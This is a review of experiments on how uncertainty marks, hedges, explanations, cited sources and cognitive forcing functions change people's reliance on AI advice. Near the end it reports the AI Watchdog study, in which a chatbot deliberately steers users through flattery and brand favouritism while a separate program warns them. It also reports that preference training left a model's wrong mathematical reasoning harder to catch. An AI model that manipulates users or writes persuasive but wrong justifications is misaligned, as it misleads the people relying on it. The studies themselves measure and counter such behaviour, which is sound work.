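One possible reason that marking doubtful words makes people agree more with an answer is that they take the absence of a mark as a sign of approval. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring short stretches of text, warns that readers may infer that someone has checked everything left unhighlighted. The danger is greatest with methods that generate several answers and look for disagreements between them. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, the claim gets a low uncertainty score and no highlight.

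A wrong answer may also consist mostly of sound parts. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts in a question and the places where the AI's answer uses them. Its developers worried that the highlights would lead users to accept wrong answers, so they had a second AI rate each highlighted passage. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of the passages in wrong answers, compared with 6.0% in right ones. But it also gave high confidence to 73.0% of the passages in wrong answers, compared with 79.2% in right ones. A user shown these ratings would see mostly high-confidence ratings on a wrong answer.

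Marks can still help people who have already decided to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people long AI-written texts and required them to make exactly five checks on each. One text had a low, medium or high label on each sentence. The other came with a ranked list of specific doubts, each with a reason and a suggested way to check it. With the list, participants used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, but their judgments of what they checked were not measurably more accurate.

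Participants noticed this drawback. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Because checks were required, participants also didn't decide whether to check at all, which was the decision that mattered most in the medical experiment.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Kim and colleagues tested two ways of doing so with 404 people. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw the same answers without hedges, and the fourth had no AI.

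First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement to 77.6% and raised accuracy to 67.9%, but these changes were small enough that they could have been due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, though they rated its trustworthiness about the same.

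The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They were also less likely to base their final answer on the AI's.

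This checking helped most when the AI was wrong. On those questions, people in the first-person group were correct 52.0% of the time when the AI's answer had a hedge and 43.6% when it did not. On questions the AI got right, a hedge lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. But if the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same changes would have meant about two fewer correct answers from people for every hundred hedged AI answers.

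The evidence that first-person hedges ("I") work better than impersonal ones ("it") is weaker than the headline result suggests. Only the first-person group differed measurably from the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ measurably from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each hedged group, people agreed less with hedged answers than with unhedged ones, and the drop was larger for impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than for first-person hedges (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The clearest difference between the phrasings was that only the first-person version made people less willing to use the system again.

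About 21% of participants who saw the first-person phrasing attributed the AI's uncertainty to its own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal phrasing. The impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources.

### When readers cannot check

Randomly placed hedges helped in the medical experiment because people could look up the answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges on people who could not look it up. The 210 participants read recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. Most participants could not see the board and relied on the AI's message alone. Participants chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

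With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones. The researchers then changed what the messages contained.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| With a description, and hedges on about half the wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
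| With a description, and hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

The last two rows use the same hedging phrases. When the researchers placed the phrases only on wrong moves, people became much better at telling right moves from wrong ones. When they instead placed them according to the AI's own uncertainty, people did worse than with no hedges. On these moves, the AI's uncertainty predicted which were wrong no better than chance, so the hedges distracted people from the description, which was a better guide.

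The researchers could place the hedges in the third row only because they already knew which moves were wrong. Ordinary chatbots hedge more like the fourth row. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would have missed about three-quarters of the errors. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones, and hedging separated right answers from wrong with an AUC of only 56%.

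### What the model knows and what the reader hears

A model's internal probabilities often indicate whether its answer is right better than its wording does. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 301 people and three models. Participants saw a model's answer and explanation, but not its internal probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 75% to 78%, compared with 59% to 60% for participants' estimates. On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

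The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and selected those in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. The questions had four options, and most participants lacked the knowledge to answer them. Knowing that option A is doubtful does not show which of B, C or D is correct. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, by contrast, a reader who correctly rejects the AI's answer has the right one.

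Small choices of wording matter too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". Few writers would expect "pretty" and "fairly" to differ by 16 points. Steyvers and colleagues varied both wording and length, and found that, separately from wording, longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right.

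The way a chatbot marks uncertainty can therefore change users' behaviour even when its answer stays the same. In the medical experiment, the answers were identical, but marking uncertainty with shaded words raised acceptance, showing it in a diagram reduced checking, and giving it as a single percentage changed neither. Developers cannot predict these effects from the quality of the scores alone. Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.

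## Explaining the AI's advice

A confidence score can show a user that an answer is doubtful, but not what might be wrong with it. An explanation gives her reasons she can check. Designers hoped that a user who found the AI's reasons unconvincing would reject its answer. Many experiments have found no such benefit, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Others argue that people would check explanations if it were worth the effort, and that in most experiments it was not.

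### When the AI is no better than the user

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI alone did even better in these studies. In one study, people could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may only have led people to accept more advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

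They therefore tested explanations from AIs that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, with about 100 in each group after screening. In two tasks, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive. The third used four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

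One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote one or two sentences supporting the AI's answer, which they adapted from a preparation book when the answer was right and made up when it was wrong.

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which beat both the AI (84%) and people working alone (82%). With highlights added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not measurably improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's chosen answer led people to agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left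 the average unchanged.

The researchers also tried showing the evidence for the two likeliest answers, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. The second version made people agree with the AI less often in low-confidence cases, but it did not measurably improve final accuracy, perhaps because people who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves. Highlights chosen by a human expert did no better, though people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with expert highlights, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and the confidence score.

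The exception was the book reviews, where highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

### Taking an explanation as a sign of competence

Bansal and colleagues connect their results to earlier findings in psychology that even a wrong explanation makes listeners more likely to agree. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes two examples. In one study, people were more likely to let a stranger use a photocopier if he added that he had to make copies, which barely explained the request. In another, explanations that contained no information raised trust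 in a recommendation system nearly as much as real ones did.

If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, overreliance is hard to avoid, because wrong answers can come with explanations as easily as right ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that overreliance is inevitable. People override a virtual assistant that has misheard them, and few would send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

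### Checking as a cost

They propose that people choose, often without noticing, between relying on the AI and engaging with the task. Engaging can mean solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer, and either takes effort. People weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. The researchers describe the model in words, but a simple version of it is that a user will check when

increase in her chance of being right × value of being right > effort of checking

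Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a check always reveals the right answer. Checking then raises the user's chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If a right answer earns her 50 cents, the check is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns her one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and she may reasonably skip it.

An explanation can make the AI's advice easier to check, but if reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem, it gives the user no new reason to check. The model therefore predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

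Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people and a series of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one, choosing correctly about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no measurable difference on either size, but it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy on large mazes (50 by 50), which were hard to solve alone.

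The next experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, left, up, right". These described a path just as fully, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. In a follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of the three wrong suggestions they were shown. With so small a sample, the true acceptance rate may be a little above zero.

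In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A last experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

### How much of the conflict this explains

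Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that their model can account for Bansal and colleagues' results. In their view, the reviews were so easy to judge that an explanation saved little effort, while the LSAT explanations were about as hard to check as the questions were to answer. Participants' reports give this some support. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 17% on the reviews and 2% on the LSAT said they had used them to check the AI.

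This is a good explanation of why overreliance did not fall, but not of why it rose. If an explanation is too much trouble to check, we would expect people to ignore it, as they did with the written directions. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations led people to accept more wrong advice. The model can account for this if explanations make the AI seem more accurate, and checking therefore less worthwhile. But that restates the theory that people take explanations as a sign of competence, in terms of whether checking is worth the effort.

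This effect was also less likely to appear in the maze experiments, because their designers removed features known to raise trust. They called the program "the AI" and its answers "suggestions". In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the AI was named Marvin and had a character that hovered over its chosen answer.

A larger difference is that no valid path leads to a wrong exit, so every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible error. The researchers showed that a wrong LSAT answer can come with a plausible argument by writing some themselves, and even a patient reader might find nothing wrong with it. Highlighted words in a review are weaker evidence still, since they show what influenced the AI but not whether its verdict is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations and that many real ones reveal little about whether an answer is correct.

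The model is also vague about how hard a task must be. The researchers predicted that highlights would help on medium mazes, and when the highlights didn't help, they suggested that the mazes were too easy. This may be true, but without a way to measure effort in advance, almost any null result could be explained the same way.

Giving users a different kind of evidence can help even if it is no easier to read. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which participants classified people from short profiles or biographies with an AI's help. Highlighting the features that influenced the AI did not improve overall performance, but showing similar examples did. Unlike highlights, which only direct attention to information the user already has, examples give her something to compare with the case.

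### Explanations from chatbots

Early systems gave an explanation only if a designer added one, but chatbots explain almost every answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the experiment on first-person hedges, tested the effect of such explanations. In the study, 308 people each answered eight questions with the help of an AI that was right on four. The questions were yes-or-no or either-or, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

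| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rating of the justification, AI right (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification, AI wrong (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Final answers correct, AI right on half | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
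| Final answers correct, AI right on 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

The last row is a projection from the agreement rates in the first two. When the AI gave no explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the questions came from books of surprising facts, and the wrong answer often sounded more likely.

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 out of 7 and those for wrong answers 5.51, which helps explain why agreement rose for both. Explanations also made people more confident and less curious. When the AI was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing an answer alone, but only 28% did after seeing an explanation.

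Sources raised agreement with the AI's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones, partly because some people read them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because more careful participants opened sources. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and even those who did usually gave the AI's answer when it was wrong. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's links.

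Whether to show explanations as well as sources depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that was right half the time, people did best with sources alone. If they agreed at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would do best with both, because the extra agreement that came with explanations would usually be with right answers.

### When the explanation contradicts the answer

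Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

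A contradiction is the closest equivalent in a written answer to a maze path that goes through a wall, because readers can find it without knowing the subject and it shows that something must be wrong. Yet about seven in ten people still accepted these answers. The three contradictions arose by accident on three particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, much as the blue path showed where the AI had gone wrong in the mazes.

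### Fluent, longer and two-sided explanations

Most wrong explanations have no obvious fault, and readers may judge them by how they sound or, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, by their length. Training a model to write answers that people prefer may worsen the problem.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a model's written reasoning helps a reader judge its answer. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without seeing the reasoning. Their score is the reader's average accuracy across the four groups once the reasoning is visible:

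verifiability = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) ÷ 4

Equal weights prevent a reader from scoring high by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Most of the readers were other language models, which the researchers had compared with 19 students.

For one small model, training on people's preferences made errors in school mathematics harder to catch. When readers had at first misjudged a wrong answer, the model's reasoning helped them catch the error 72% of the time before this training and 60% after it. More accurate models also tended to have lower verifiability scores, perhaps partly because their remaining mistakes are on harder questions.

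Adding information from outside the reasoning helped, such as the results of a fact-check or discrepancies with the model's other attempts at a mathematics problem, but rewriting the reasoning in a different style did not. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it, so it did not help them on problems they could mostly work out alone.

Another approach is to give arguments for and against the AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on 125 people with a high-school education. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to engineering entrance exam problems from India. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of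 the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

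The researchers overstate the contrast when they conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong, and that reasoning traces persuaded people regardless of correctness. In their data, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and the gap between the two was as large as with the two-sided explanation. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so differences of several points could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations may still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, since people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But a similar attempt by Bansal and colleagues did not measurably improve accuracy, so the case for them is weak so far.

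The same experiment gives clearer evidence that a satisfying explanation can mislead. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, given only the answer it had to defend. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

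Explanations from language models do not always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with LSAT questions in which the explanations raised agreement with right advice from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong advice that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

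### When an explanation helps people verify an answer

How much a user can learn from checking an explanation depends on how often the explanation for a wrong answer would pass her check. Let p be the AI's accuracy, r the share of right answers whose explanations look sound to her, and s the share of wrong answers whose explanations look sound. If an explanation looks sound, the chance that the answer is right is

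p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × s)

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and 90% of its explanations for right answers look sound to a user who checks them. If 80% of its explanations for wrong answers also look sound, a sound-looking explanation raises the chance that the answer is right only from 75% to 77%. If only 10% of the explanations for wrong answers look sound, the chance rises to 96%. Checking may take the same effort in both cases, but it is much more useful in the second.

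The mazes were like the second case, since a careful look would expose any wrong path. Kim and colleagues' explanations were more like the first, since people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally. This is why making an explanation shorter or clearer is not always enough. It makes checking easier, but users will still miss the error if nothing in the explanation reveals it.

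An explanation can pass or fail a user's check whether or not it describes how the AI reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it describes that process, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats faithfulness as separate from whether people find an explanation plausible or useful. Faithfulness matters to a developer looking for the cause of an error. But a user can verify a path through a maze, or a proof, without knowing how anyone found it, and may be unable to assess a faithful account of an AI's reasoning.

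An explanation helps a user verify an answer if she can use it to spot a wrong answer with less work than solving the problem herself, and if she cares enough about being right to do so. Links to good sources and contradictions marked by software can meet these conditions. A fluent paragraph defending a single answer often does not, especially on a subject the user doesn't know. It then mainly makes her more willing to agree, which improves her decisions when the AI is usually right and worsens them when it is usually wrong.

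## Making users think before they accept advice

An explanation can only help people who examine it, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely do. They drew on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast thinking that relies on rules of thumb from slow, analytical thinking that takes effort. On this view, users follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is, rather than weighing each piece of advice.

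Doctors often misdiagnose patients even when they have the knowledge they need, because they are biased or put the facts together badly. Some hospitals interrupt quick judgments with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" or a requirement to rule out an alternative. These interventions are called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that they improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance, and adapted the idea to AI advice.

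### The meal-planning experiment

Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. They chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from a separate list of about ten. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

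A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in a photo of each meal and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. It showed how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. The AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few. A careful user could catch this mistake by comparing the AI's list with the photo.

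Some participants had no AI. Others saw the advice and explanation immediately, and one version added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The remaining three versions used forcing functions. One hid the advice until users clicked to see it, one required them to answer before seeing it and then let them revise, and one made them wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. All three controlled when people saw the advice. Some later papers describe the experiment as asking people to consider why the advice might be wrong, but none of the three versions did this.

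The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the results of 199. Most of those they excluded had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant tried two versions of the interface. Each version had 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong on three of them.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
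| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI misidentified the ingredient to replace, people followed it 64% of the time with explanations and 48% of the time with forcing functions. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with explanations and 27% with forcing functions, compared with 49% for people who judged the same meals without an AI. Forcing functions therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing functions did not differ measurably from one another.

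### Why accuracy did not rise overall

Across all the meals, people did about equally well with explanations and with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing functions also reduced reliance on correct advice. The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how much. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the share of right choices on those meals was about

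with explanations: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

with forcing functions: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

On these meals, choosing the right ingredient meant agreeing with the AI. This means forcing lowered acceptance of right advice by about 5 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 16. The gap between the two grew from about 8 points to 19, so people seem to have become both more cautious and better at telling right advice from wrong.

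This improvement raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so the two effects would cancel out with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The simulated AI was close to that level. If the same rates held, forcing would add about seven right choices per hundred meals with an AI that was right half the time, and lose two or three with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

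Forcing users to think before they accept advice may therefore be most useful when reserved for doubtful cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest doing so for the small share of decisions where it is likely to help, identified partly by the AI's uncertainty. Using uncertainty this way would require a confidence score that tends to be lower when the AI is wrong.

### Do people dislike what helps them?

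Participants rated each version on five-point scales after using it. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least liked the interfaces that reduced overreliance the most. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more and were keener to use the system made fewer correct choices. Those who found the task harder were more likely to identify the right ingredient.

These correlations do not show that the forcing functions caused the dislike. People who trust an AI are likely to follow it more with any interface, and therefore to do worse when it is wrong. Participants who were more eager to use the system also identified the right ingredient less often when the AI was right, perhaps because people who were worse at the task were more grateful for help.

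In a direct comparison of the interfaces, average trust was only slightly lower with forcing than with explanations (3.72, compared with 3.91), as was willingness to use the system frequently (3.62, compared with 3.78). Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. People did rate the forcing versions as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64), but not as making the task more difficult (2.84, compared with 2.86).

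Even mild dislike matters when people can stop using a product. But the evidence for a trade-off between effectiveness and preference is weaker than it first appears from the correlations, and it varied with how much people like to think.

### Who benefited from being made to think

Participants also answered four questions measuring need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the researchers split participants at the median score, the higher-scoring half got both choices right on 44% of all meals, compared with 23% for the other half.

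| | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

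Forcing helped both groups identify the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, with gains of 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The groups differed more in the share of people getting both choices right, which rose by 9 points in the high group and 3 in the low group, though the low group's rise could have been due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. The concern is reasonable, but a measurable gain in one group and an unclear gain in the other don't establish that the groups responded differently. Each person saw only three wrong suggestions per interface, and both groups had similar gains in spotting the right ingredient.

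People high in need for cognition gained more from the forcing versions than people low in it, yet they trusted and liked those versions less than the plain explanations. People low in need for cognition rated the two about the same, so the researchers suggest that stricter forcing might help people who are less inclined to think hard without putting them off.

### Questions about an AI's plan

A delay gives the user time to think but no guidance on what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions that include specific questions. They studied the plans that many AI assistants now show before or alongside a long piece of work. A plan lets the user catch a mistaken approach early, but she may accept the plan as uncritically as any other AI output.

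The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a matching draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had built an error into three of the plans. One had a mistaken step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

After reading the plan and draft, participants rated how ready the work was to use. The next stage depended on their group:

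- The assumptions group picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted in proposing it.
- The what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- The control group clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback to the AI. An answer counted as overreliance if the feedback accepted a plan that contained an error.

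In the main results, overreliance was lowest in the group asked the assumptions question and highest in the group asked the what-if question. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed measurably from the control group, which was asked no question.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives accuracy as 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with none and 58% with the what-if question. This reverses the order in the main results, although the researchers call the two consistent. It also reverses the results for the tasks, so that faulty plans appear easier to judge than sound ones. The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted wrong judgments as right. If so, the assumptions question substantially reduced errors, with people misjudging 33% of plans when asked it and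 52% when asked no question. But the paper reports this difference as significant in one test and not in another.

### Why one question worked better than the other

One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed separately had skimmed a draft, had only a vague impression of it, and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions question led this person back to a particular step, which turned out to rely on information missing from the task materials.

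Ghosh and colleagues argue that a plan's steps already contain its assumptions, so a reader can find them without much effort. Answering the what-if question is harder because the reader has to imagine a different plan and follow its consequences. Some interviewees found it tiring or disruptive.

Asking what-if questions may also direct attention away from the error. Suppose a plan for summarising customer reviews assumes that all the reviewers use the same version of an app, when half use an older one. Asking what the plan assumes could reveal the mistake. Asking what would happen if the summary step failed would show that the step matters, but not that it depends on a false assumption. The what-if group also considered only the step they thought most critical, while the assumptions group looked at more than one step on average, although they only had to look at one.

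The assumptions question also gave participants more information about the plan than the what-if question did. For each step, GPT-4o had written a likely assumption and a false alternative for participants to choose from, while the what-if question came from a fixed template. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of being prompted to think.

The questions also didn't clearly produce the kinds of thinking the researchers intended. The researchers designed the assumptions question to make people analyse arguments and the what-if question to make them test hypotheses. When participants described how the questions had affected them, the assumptions group showed more signs of testing hypotheses and the what-if group more signs of analysing arguments, although this difference could be due to chance.

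Asking both questions did not measurably reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the combination divided people's attention, and participants did rate it as more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone. A second question also helps only if it exposes errors that the first misses. If the what-if question exposed few such errors, including it would mainly create more work.

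People nevertheless rated the combination as more helpful than either question alone. Ghosh and colleagues report that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the two ratings did not differ measurably. In the interviews, where each person tried both, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. The preference for answering both is better supported. A longer review may seem more helpful even when it catches no more mistakes, because users can feel how much thinking they have done but don't see the errors they have missed.

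### Mixed results in later experiments

Some later experiments support making users do part of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave gaps for the user to fill. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduced it less than full explanations did, so the gaps may not have caused the reduction.

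Requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's advice failed in a recent medical experiment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and could revise their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they made it correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

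Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. The answer-first group's unaided answers had not become measurably less accurate, so their accuracy fell because they gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to blame themselves when they and the AI disagreed. Only six of the 48 mentioned, without being asked, that the AI had become less reliable.

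The experiment had only 24 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The last recordings were also unusual because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and its visual display. But the experiment does show that forming an independent view is not enough if the user lacks the confidence to keep it.

*AI Watchdog* tested the effect of requiring people to reply in writing to warnings about a chatbot. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program could warn them when it detected such an attempt. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with warnings they could dismiss. When they also had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not measurably different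 from the rate without warnings.

The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. The two kinds of warning did not differ measurably in their effects, so the reply may have made no difference. Because the experiment counted only recommendations that people had reason to resist, it cannot show whether the simple warning improved judgment or just made people more cautious.

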